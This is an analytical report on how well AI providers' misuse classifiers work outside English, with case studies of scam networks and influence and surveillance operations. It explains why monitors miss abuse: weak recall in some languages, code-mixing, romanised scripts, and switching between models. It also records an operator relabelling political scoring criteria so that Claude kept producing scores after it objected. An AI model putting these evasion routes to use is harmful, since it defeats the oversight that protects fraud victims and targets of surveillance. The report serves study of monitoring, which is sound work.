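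Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning real conversations looked on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating for each group of similar conversations with how often the classifiers flagged that group. The correlation was 0.71, so the two methods generally agreed but differed on many groups. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Scammers have also used ChatGPT largely for translation, but the comparison doesn't establish whether Anthropic's classifiers missed translated scams too. Clio can sort conversations by language, but it doesn't sort them by geography, to protect privacy, so it couldn't compare Portuguese conversations from Brazil with those from Portugal.

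Newer figures mostly concern refusals. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, with "minimal differences" across seven languages. The seven included Hindi but not Bengali, Urdu, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Spanish or Portuguese.

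Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that output quality varies by language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's scores on difficult prompts by type of harm, but OpenAI's other safeguards were switched off for these tests, so the scores can't show what the company's monitoring catches in any language.

AI providers can publish results by language, as OpenAI (2026) did in the model card for Privacy Filter, a tool that finds personal information in text. The breakdown was meant to show readers whether the overall score hid large differences between languages. OpenAI also ran extra tests in languages that were rare or absent in the tool's training data. A similar table for its fraud classifiers would answer much of the question of how well misuse detection works in languages other than English.

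### Do better models close the gap?

The gap between languages has narrowed for general ability. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists four sets of Claude scores by language. In the lowest-scoring set, Yoruba is at 87.0% and Hindi at 96.6%, a gap of almost ten points. In the highest-scoring set, they are at 98.5% and 99.4%, a gap of less than one point. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, so at least some of this improvement should carry over to detection. The models in the African test are also a generation or more behind the best current ones, so today's gap is probably smaller than its scores suggest.

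Cost is one reason not to assume that the gap has closed. Classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, so a provider may well use a small, cheap model for the initial check, and small models tend to be worse in less common languages. When everything was in an African language, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 and its 70-billion-parameter model scored 76.5.

The other reason is that a bigger model isn't always better. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 52.0 when everything was in an African language, while the smaller one scored 78.3. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training, mostly on English examples, made the larger model too specialised. That is a guess, because they didn't retrain the model to test it, and the ordinary 120-billion-parameter version also did worse than its 20-billion-parameter counterpart.

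### Why detection gets worse

Classifiers learn from labelled examples of abuse, which are scarce in most languages, so developers often use translated examples. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier meant to work in 100 languages but trained on safety data translated into only 13 well-resourced ones. Its developers grouped the languages by similarity and relied on what the classifier learned from those 13 carrying over to the others in each group. This takes much less work than collecting examples in 100 languages, but the training data includes no abuse originally written by Hausa speakers, for example.

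Testing with translated prompts hides the problem. In the joint test, some prompts kept foreign names and references to Japanese celebrities, so they were unlike what a local user would type. Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese prompts found that some requests were no longer harmful. For example, one asked about copying T.S. Eliot, whose work is out of copyright in Canada.

Relying on tests translated from English could be even more of a problem for fraud. A test translated into Swahili might include a fake message from an American bank but no fake M-Pesa message, so a classifier could pass it without being able to detect any of the phrases that Kenyan scammers use. Local scam vocabulary also changes quickly, and a model trained a year earlier may miss an expression that is obviously suspicious to someone in Nairobi.

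Another difficulty is code-mixing, the use of two languages in one message, which is common in cities such as Delhi and Lagos. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, lists code-mixing, dialect and writing a language in a different script among the things that can weaken a model's safeguards. Zhao and colleagues ran their classifiers on an older set of 315 code-mixed prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.77 on a similar set of single-language prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard had 0.63, compared with 0.80. PolyGuard did slightly better on the mixed prompts (0.81 against 0.78), so training can apparently solve much of this problem.

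Many people type Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters with no standard spelling, so one word can appear in several forms. A classifier that learned Hindi from Devanagari text may not recognise any of them. How much this lowers recall is an open question. The test sets built by Abdullahi and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Vij and colleagues contain no Hindi, Urdu or Bengali in any script, though these are among the most widely spoken languages in South Asia.

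### Few tests cover fraud

The African test covers misinformation, stereotypes, hate speech, expert advice and matters of public interest. Some of its questions are about finance, but fraud isn't one of its themes. The joint test has 100 prompts on non-violent crime, which includes money laundering and tax evasion, but it doesn't score scams separately.

A later exercise in the same series, described in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, did cover fraud, along with leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. But it tested how safely AI agents behave when carrying out tasks on a user's behalf, not whether a monitor would notice a scammer using one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor, but this also concerns the model's own behaviour rather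 than monitoring.

None of these tests measures how much fraud a classifier catches in Hindi, Swahili or Portuguese. Results for hate speech are a poor substitute because hate speech usually contains hostile words. A message offering $300 a day for writing reviews has no such words, so a classifier has to recognise the scheme.

### How recall changes the count

Differences in recall distort any comparison between languages, even if the provider publishes every flag. The share of conversations that a classifier flags has two parts, correct flags and false positives:

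*flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)*

Specificity is the share of legitimate conversations that the classifier leaves unflagged. Rearranging gives the true prevalence:

*prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)*

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a provider flags 0.5% of conversations in some language. The table shows the true rate of misuse that would imply for different invented values of recall and specificity.

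| Recall | Specificity | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.8% | 0.50% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 1.01% |
| 60% | 99.6% | 0.17% |
| 30% | 99.6% | 0.34% |

If recall is 30% instead of 60%, the same flag rate means twice as much abuse. Suppose 1% of conversations are abusive in both English and Swahili, and specificity is 99.8% in both, but recall is 60% in English and 30% in Swahili. The provider would flag about 0.8% of English conversations and 0.5% of Swahili ones, so English would seem to have 60% more abuse.

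Specificity matters even more, because nearly all conversations are legitimate. If 0.5% of conversations are flagged, a drop in specificity from 99.8% to 99.6% cuts the implied prevalence by two-thirds. At 99.5%, false positives alone could account for every flag. Estimating prevalence from flag rates therefore requires measuring both sensitivity and specificity in each language, which means checking a sample of unflagged conversations as well as the flagged ones. Results from public tests can't replace these measurements, because such tests contain many more difficult borderline cases than ordinary traffic.

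### False positives and legitimate users

A provider could raise recall in a weak language by making the classifier more sensitive there, but this would also wrongly flag more legitimate users. In both the first and third rows of the table, a million conversations produce 5,000 flags, but about 2,000 are wrong in the first row and about 4,000 in the third. If human reviewers don't read the language well, they will overturn fewer of these mistakes.

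In the joint test, the AI judge made errors of this kind in Swahili, marking some safe responses as unsafe. One prompt was a question about what to do after someone hacks your online tax account. The model answered a slightly different question, about how to view the account's transactions, and the judge rated this harmless reply unacceptable.

People trying to avoid fraud are especially exposed to being wrongly flagged. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a suspicious message is genuine pastes in the same text that a scammer might ask it to polish, and only the accompanying question shows the difference. A classifier that performs poorly in the user's language is more likely to miss that question, so making it more sensitive could flag some of the people it was supposed to protect.

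## A Cambodian scam network that targeted Indonesian men

One published case shows that a provider can catch real fraud in a language such as Indonesian, a question that tests on public datasets can't settle. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes an operation, which OpenAI named "Date Bait," in which scammers who were very likely in Cambodia ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. But the scammers also used ChatGPT to run their office, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have caught them from their messages to victims alone.

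### From an advert to the "kill"

The scam began with paid adverts on social media for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. The scammers used ChatGPT to write the adverts and make the logo, and targeted men interested in luxury through keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier also used golf, often targeting American men in their 40s with medical jobs by replying to their posts about the sport. Five victim locations were missing from the count of earlier fraud cases, and OpenAI's later description of that earlier scam identifies one of them as the US.

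The Klub Romantis adverts linked to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man to choose a type of woman and relationship from a menu, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code.

On Telegram, the scammers combined human workers, who used ChatGPT, with automated messages sent through the API. The "receptionist" became more romantic and sexually explicit, and invited the man to a dating site called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of supposedly available women and an AI-written feed congratulating invented customers on completing "missions" and winning prizes.

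A "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete missions of his own, each costing more than the last. He might have to buy a VIP card, support a "chosen girl" in a competition or pay a hotel deposit, by bank transfer or digital wallet. The banks and wallet companies were best placed to stop the payments, but OpenAI doesn't name them or report giving them any account numbers.

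The scammers called the last and largest demand the "kill". They invented a fee, such as a "verification deposit". Once the victim had sent as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

### An extra zero

OpenAI reproduces one of these demands, a letter that a scammer shared with ChatGPT. The victim had to pay Rp 20,500,000 to correct a made-up data error, after which he would supposedly receive a "bonus" of Rp 39,860,000. OpenAI converts the payment to $12,000. The exchange rate on 18 February 2026 was Rp 16,880 to the dollar, according to Bank Indonesia's *BI-Rate Held at 4.75%* (2026), so the correct figure is about a tenth of that:

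*20,500,000 ÷ 16,880 ≈ $1,214*

An older exchange rate can't explain the difference. In CEIC's *Indonesia Rupiah Conversion Rate*, a daily series that starts in May 2013, the rupiah was never stronger than Rp 9,760 to the dollar. Even at that rate, the payment would have been worth $2,100. The most likely explanation is that someone typed an extra zero.

The slip doesn't weaken the evidence that the scam took place, since the rupiah amount comes from the scammers' letter. It could matter for OpenAI's estimate that the network may have taken in thousands of dollars a day, because the scammers kept their records in rupiah. If OpenAI made the same mistake there, the network really took in hundreds of dollars a day.

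That seems unlikely. OpenAI also estimates that the network defrauded hundreds of people a month. If it took $3,000 a day from 200 victims a month, each would have lost $450 on average, which is plausible if some faced final demands of about $1,200. If it took a tenth as much, the average loss would be only $45. But both estimates are rough and largely based on what the scammers typed.

The correct figure also shows why dollar amounts are a poor way to rank cases. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports that losses in romance scams frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A loss of $1,200 is far smaller, but it is several months' pay for a typical Indonesian worker.

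### What made the scam visible

The scammers told ChatGPT a lot about their business. They asked it for help connecting the OpenAI API, updating the fake dating site and analysing their accounts. They had it write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, the amount they planned to take at the end. The reports also tracked the performance of a "Lead Generation" department, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team". A few users identified themselves as scam workers, and one gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

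Some of the translation was also internal, between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. The Indonesian embassy in Phnom Penh has linked more than 6,000 Indonesians to scam syndicates in Cambodia, according to RRI's *More Than 6,000 Indonesians Involved in Online Scam Syndicates in Cambodia* (2026). These workers don't need AI to write to Indonesian victims, but supervisors who can't read Indonesian need a translation to follow the workers' activity. That gave OpenAI a Chinese version of some of the material, as in the "Wrong Number" scam.

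OpenAI would have had much less evidence without the office work. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations that imitated the early stages of a romance scam, when the scammer builds trust but doesn't yet ask for money. They ran these through three moderation tools available to developers. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%, but every flag was for a harmless message. For example, OpenAI's tool classed a message containing "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

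Llama Guard did much better on more explicit scams. It flagged 97.6% of conversations with fake tax demands and 75.6% of those in which a scammer claimed to have overpaid for something and asked for the difference back. This suggests that the early flirting in Date Bait would have been hard to recognise as fraud in any language, while the final demands and "kill" reports would have been much easier. OpenAI's own monitoring also has an advantage over these tools because it can follow an account over time.

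The scam may also have attracted attention because its chats were sexually explicit. Klub Romantis claimed to be an escort service, so a classifier for sexual content could have flagged the chats without detecting any fraud. OpenAI doesn't disclose what started the investigation. In the same report, it credits Meta with the lead for a Russian influence operation in Africa, so the lack of a similar credit here makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI found Date Bait itself.

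### Two other Cambodian networks

The same report describes "False Witness", another scam that very likely came from Cambodia. The scammers offered to recover money people had lost to earlier frauds. They invented at least six law firms, impersonated real American lawyers and set up a copy of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) website. They promised to charge nothing until victims had their money back, then asked for deposits, consultation fees or a 15% "service fee". They used ChatGPT to produce a fake New York bar association card and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere.

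OpenAI mentions no staff records or victim lists in this case, so it can evidently catch some scams without them. But forged lawyers' credentials are much more conspicuous than flirting, and the method was already well known in the US. In August 2025, IC3 updated a June 2024 warning about fake law firms. It told people to be suspicious of lawyers who ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards, or who refuse to appear on camera. At least one of the impersonated law firms had also issued an alert. OpenAI doesn't say that either warning led it to the accounts, but both described what its investigators could look for. OpenAI cites no similar warning from Indonesian police, banks or regulators in the Date Bait case.

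The third network, which OpenAI described in July 2026, probably operated in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. It ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its workers also posed as police officers to demand fines for invented crimes. They used ChatGPT to forge passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

The Poipet network's office work was at least as revealing as Date Bait's. Users kept records of workers' debts, fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions about expired visas. They made adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. But OpenAI began investigating only after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's software may already have flagged some of the accounts. If it hadn't, revealing office work doesn't guarantee that a network will be caught.

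| | Date Bait | False Witness | Poipet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Indonesian men | People who had already lost money to fraud | Not stated |
| Languages named | Indonesian, Chinese | English | Not stated |
| Where scammers met targets | Social media adverts, Telegram | Social media, websites, Telegram | WhatsApp, Telegram |
| Payment | Bank transfer, digital wallet | Cryptocurrency | Deposits, method not stated |
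| Office work in ChatGPT | Accounts, victim lists, staff performance | None described | Workers' debts, fines and visas |
| Lead | Not stated | Not stated | WhatsApp |

WhatsApp had already worked with OpenAI to disrupt a scam centre in Cambodia. SecurityWeek's *WhatsApp Takes Down 6.8 Million Accounts Linked to Criminal Scam Centers* reports that Meta announced this in August 2025, along with WhatsApp's removal of 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in six months. But WhatsApp can't see conversations on Telegram, where Date Bait's scammers took their victims. Meta could at most have noticed the adverts, if they ran on Facebook or Instagram.

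Date Bait therefore shows that OpenAI can catch a fraud aimed at Indonesians. But it provided evidence from both office work and messages to victims, so this one case doesn't show how much each contributed to its detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would catch 10% of scams from the messages alone and 80% from the office work alone. If the two chances are independent, it would catch 82% of scams that provide both kinds of evidence but only 10% of those that provide just the messages.

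Better evidence would be a scam that OpenAI found without a tip and whose operators used ChatGPT only to write to victims in a language like Indonesian. "Wrong Number", with its messages in Swahili and Kinyarwanda, comes fairly close, but its operators translated the chats through Chinese. The Nigerian investment scam aimed at Latin America also falls short. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that its operators asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people there with adverts, hide their location and avoid social media platforms' restrictions. Those requests would look suspicious even if the messages to victims didn't.

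### How scam-centre workers use AI

Scam centres are sites where many workers, some of them trafficked, run online fraud. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with them, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom were trafficking survivors. From late 2024 they asked 34 interviewees about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their English, translate messages and draft replies, often by pasting in the victim's side of the chat. Their bosses, who feared government surveillance, told them to avoid Chinese models.

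The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the 34 may come from relatively few sites. Still, the result suggests that scam compounds commonly use ChatGPT. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), a Kenyan freed from one compound called ChatGPT the most-used AI tool there. His job was to pose as a wealthy investor and persuade at least two American estate agents a day to deposit money.

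If use is this common, OpenAI's published cases cover very little of it. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 reports describe nine fraud networks from the region, including Date Bait and False Witness. Nine is less than 2% of 500, though a network can occupy several sites or share one with other networks, and OpenAI doesn't publish every case it finds.

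Many of the victims live outside English-speaking markets. ABC News' *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. The article's examples come from ten places, none of them an English-speaking market, and include a student in Indonesia, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina.

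Koorimannil worked with specialised software that had built-in AI models. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of such tools for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates international crime. One tool, KT Smart Translation, lets a scammer chat on 14 platforms in more than 100 languages, using ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL or the Korean service Papago. It saves the chats, and a supervisor can have them translated into Chinese at any time. Another, CloudSeven, monitors workers' screens, writes reports on their behaviour and can connect to more than 20 AI models and model services.

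These programs do much of the office work that Date Bait's staff did by typing into ChatGPT. With KT, OpenAI might receive only isolated passages to translate, through an account belonging to the software company, or nothing if the scammer chose DeepL. Banning users from one model also achieves less when the software lets them switch to another. OpenAI banned three accounts for supporting online scams after another outside lead, this time from the news agency AP, which shared what it had learned about these tools.

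Police raids could also make the evidence harder to find. Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025, and in August 2026 its government declared that no scam compounds remained. But *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that operators have been moving to other countries and rebuilding on a smaller scale. In late October, a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia was advertising for a "model" in Pakistan, on terms typical of recruitment for romance-scam video calls. Smaller groups have less need for departmental reports, and groups whose members share a language don't need to translate them.

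Full automation would remove even more of the office work. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one run by AI models, without telling them that either was a machine. When each partner then asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. The study was small, and its volunteers came mostly from a university and had no money at stake. Insiders told the researchers that trafficked workers still cost less than API access, but the researchers expect falling prices to change that. An automated version of Date Bait would have no Indonesian workers to supervise, so OpenAI would have to recognise the scam from the instructions to the model and the messages to the victims.

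## Political misuse in Bangladesh, Africa and Latin America

Published political cases with a named target outside English-speaking markets are more common than published fraud cases, which are rare. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes only one scam case but nine influence operations, all of which had at least some targets outside English-speaking markets. The operators include Russian state media workers, an advertising agency in France and one person in rural Bangladesh with a script.

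Anthropic and OpenAI rate these operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to Category 6. The rating rises as material spreads to more platforms, reaches mainstream media (Category 4) and draws responses from public figures (Category 5).

### Bengali fake news from 29 accounts

In Gaibandha District in Bangladesh, one person used Claude to invent political news in Bengali. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power after an uprising in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The person wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py", which sent Claude the same request each time for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which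 amounts to about 100 requests.

The operator turned the stories into audio and video, and a second script scheduled uploads to YouTube at least a month ahead. The operator meant the videos for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural Awami League supporters who couldn't read well. The operator wanted the stories simple enough that "even village people understand", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

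Anthropic found the network through its own investigations, so a provider can catch abuse in Bengali without a tip. But Anthropic had clues besides the Bengali text. The operator rotated through 29 accounts, sent requests in a rigid format and put the English words "fake news" in the program's name. Someone who typed similar requests by hand from one account would have left far fewer clues.

Anthropic rated the operation Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several Bangladesh-focused channels across the three platforms. It couldn't identify the channels that carried the full output, and it saw no sign of a wider audience. The lack of such signs is less reassuring than it would be for written posts, because a spoken livestream is hard to search for afterwards.

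### Batches of 50 posts in Kenya

The Kenyan operator asked Claude for exactly 50 posts at a time and wanted them to read like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up ahead of the 2027 election. The operator chose the messages and often supplied drafts, which Claude made sound more natural. In several sessions, Claude also built a small tool for copying the whole batch at once.

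Anthropic doesn't give the total number of posts or name their language, though the hashtags, such as #PowerReliefKE, are in English. It rated the operation Category 1 because the posts did not spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

OpenAI provided the lead by telling Anthropic about banned users returning to ChatGPT. Anthropic might well have missed the operation otherwise, because 50 short posts about electricity prices look a lot like ordinary marketing. The operator also used the same template to promote Kenyan shops, with a link in every fifth post.

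### A radio station in Bangui

Anthropic removed only one account for the operation in the Central African Republic, fewer than for the Bangladeshi one, but the operation reached further. The Russian-speaking media coordinator of a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, used Claude every day to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French stories, working with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The coordinator also got Russian material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange.

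Claude also did much of the station's personnel work. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored journalists' articles against political criteria and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the coordinator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. He also forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have exposed them to arrest or worse, so the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

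Anthropic rated the operation Category 4 because the station broadcast the material daily and other local outlets carried it. Anthropic doesn't say what language the scripts were in.

INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices, one for ChatGPT and one for Claude, with a Western name and the address of a flat in Madrid. INPACT, the group behind All Eyes on Wagner, tied them to a leading member of Politology in the Central African Republic. Politology is Wagner's former influence branch, now under Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic removed an account whose operator it linked to the same organisation. If the Claude invoice was for that account, Anthropic's own billing records would have shown an address in Spain.

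Other Russian operations in Africa left more visible traces. Anthropic banned four accounts that wrote for Russian state media, and found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text word for word. OpenAI (2025) described the "Stop News" operation, which promoted a brand called Newstop Africa alongside real news outlets, probably to borrow their credibility. Its operators also made adverts for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites, so they may have been a commercial firm that sold propaganda among other services. *Russia Runs ChatGPT-Powered Propaganda Farms to Target Africa* (Kabachynskyi) highlights two more Russian cases from OpenAI's February 2026 report.

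The network of about 70 fake news sites that covered the Democratic Republic of Congo was also commercial. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and their other main targets were Brazil, France and the US. Of those articles, 318 (less than 4%) were about the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most of the material got little response, and Anthropic rated the network Category 2.

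### Phone surveillance in Mali

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every person in the country. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match phone users to the national biometric register.

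Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant had the warrant check removed from the system's dossier-writing component, so an intelligence officer can get a report on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic cites findings by Human Rights Watch and the US State Department that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

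Lakana 360 could affect far more people than the Bangladeshi, Kenyan or Central African operations, but it has no Breakout rating because that scale measures how far published material spreads. The ban did little to protect those people because the intelligence service runs the system with a local model, and Anthropic cannot see the dossiers that model writes.

Anthropic doesn't report what led it to the case or what language the prompts were in. The language may not have mattered much, because the consultant mainly wanted software, and code that sorts phone records looks similar whoever requests it. In an Iranian surveillance case, Claude refused openly political profiling but often agreed to build the tools for it. Even a classifier fluent in French or Bambara would have difficulty recognizing this kind of misuse if nothing in the request revealed its purpose.

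### Russian and Chinese campaigns in Latin America

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. Antoniuk reports that they used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia.

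The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. In one, they described posing as an education authority in Lima and telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

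The operators also spread fake recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one from May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed water-company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government had to deny the claim. In Ecuador, the Ukrainian consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians in fake clips.

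The operation's other main project was a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a source on relations between India and Latin America. The operators ran it through an invented woman, "Mia Clark", and hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. People wrote these articles, so OpenAI could not have found them by looking for text generated by ChatGPT. OpenAI knew about the centre because the operators discussed its staff and salaries with ChatGPT.

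The operators' reports are unreliable evidence of what they achieved. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned readers not to accept their claims at face value. This also makes them harder to identify. They claimed responsibility for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether the operators belonged to Politology or were claiming someone else's work.

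The Category 5 rating is better supported, because the news articles and the politician's reaction are public. But the reaction came from Poland, so the rating is weak evidence of how many people in Peru the operation persuaded. NPR, Antoniuk and Johnson don't report how OpenAI first found the accounts.

An earlier Chinese operation may have paid some news sites to publish its articles, one of which was marked as sponsored. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to translate and expand articles critical of the US into Spanish. OpenAI matched 19 published articles to text from its models: 14 in Peru, two each in Mexico and Ecuador, and one in Spain. Some appeared on the day ChatGPT produced them. OpenAI rated the operation Category 4 because the newspapers had many readers, though it couldn't measure how many people read the articles.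 The report doesn't name a lead that pointed OpenAI to the operation.

### Mostly foreign prompts, but some local operators

| Case | Language | Scale | Reach | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Bengali output | 29 accounts, at least 300 stories | Category 3 | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Kenya | Not stated; hashtags in English | One account, batches of 50 posts | Category 1 | OpenAI |
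| Central African Republic | Russian-speaking operator; output not stated | One account, daily broadcasts | Category 4 | INPACT |
| Mali | Not stated | One account, about 25 million SIM cards | Not rated | Not stated |
| Dark Clark | Mostly Russian prompts | More than 60 articles from the front organisation | Category 5 | Not reported |
| Sponsored Discontent | Chinese prompts, Spanish and English output | 19 matched articles | Category 4 for the articles | Not stated |

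In both Latin American cases, the operators gave their instructions in Russian or Chinese, so OpenAI could have recognised much of the activity without reading Spanish, just as it could read the Chinese side of the "Wrong Number" scam. It wouldn't have that advantage with a Peruvian who used Spanish prompts to deceive other Peruvians. The cases are therefore good evidence that OpenAI investigates foreign interference in Latin America, but weak evidence that it would notice abuse by Latin Americans.

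The operators in the Bangladeshi, Kenyan and Malian cases targeted people in their own countries, which doesn't happen in any of OpenAI's fraud cases. Those in Gaibandha and Kenya didn't need translation. They wanted a lot of natural-sounding text quickly, which would be just as useful for sending fake job offers. This makes it less likely that domestic fraud is missing from the reports because scammers who don't need translation have no use for AI.

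### Why politics is more visible than fraud

Political operations have a community of outside investigators, while most local fraud has no close equivalent. INPACT had followed Politology for months before Anthropic published its case. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) reports that in February INPACT worked with several media organisations on 74 leaked documents about the network, which the newspaper The Continent had obtained. This work probably helped INPACT see the significance of two software invoices from Madrid. Providers also learn from each other's reports. In October 2025, OpenAI said that a case published by Anthropic had helped it link an influence operation to one it had disrupted the year before.

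Only two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with a tip. Anthropic found the other seven, including the Bangladeshi one, through its own detection systems or investigations, so tips are probably not the main reason for the gap.

Anthropic may depend more on outsiders to find operators in Africa than elsewhere. The two cases that began with tips are the only two influence operations that Anthropic places in Africa, in Kenya and the Central African Republic. If the two tips had been spread randomly over the nine cases, the chance of both landing on those two would be 1 in 36, or about 3%. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because the pattern was chosen after looking at the data.

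Providers also have a particular interest in hostile governments. OpenAI's February 2025 report describes its work partly as supporting efforts by the US and its allies against "adversaries and other malicious actors". When OpenAI reported the Chinese campaign about American data centres, it said the case mattered because the operators were testing messages against US AI infrastructure, even though they didn't seem to have changed anyone's mind. Sponsored Discontent also fits this interest, since its articles were about the United States.

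This explains OpenAI's choices better than Anthropic's. Only four of Anthropic's nine influence operations involved a government or its media and propaganda bodies. The other five came from companies, individuals and an exiled opposition movement. The Kenyan and Bangladeshi operators had no known link to any foreign power. Anthropic seems to care about political deception whoever is behind it. The Kenyan operator used the same method to fake enthusiasm for a minister and for shops, but Anthropic presented the case as political. If the operator had worked only for shops, the case probably wouldn't have appeared in the report.

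The remaining explanation is that propaganda has to be public to work, so investigators can compare it with what a model wrote, whereas a scammer's messages usually stay between the scammer and the victim. Public material does help. Anthropic saw signs of coordination when the fake news sites published nearly identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and OpenAI could list the news sites that ran the Chinese operators' articles. An OpenAI Forum event described investigators using AI agents to spot suspicious patterns and support this kind of open-source research.

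Anthropic's September 2026 report describes at least seven surveillance operations but only one scam, even though surveillance is as private as fraud. If public posts were what made abuse visible to providers, reports of both should be about equally rare. State-aligned organisations ran nearly all the surveillance, so the comparison suggests that providers' interest in state power explains the pattern better than public posts do. The comparison is imperfect because surveillance operators often upload target lists and government templates that make their purpose obvious, though scam centres also upload victim lists.

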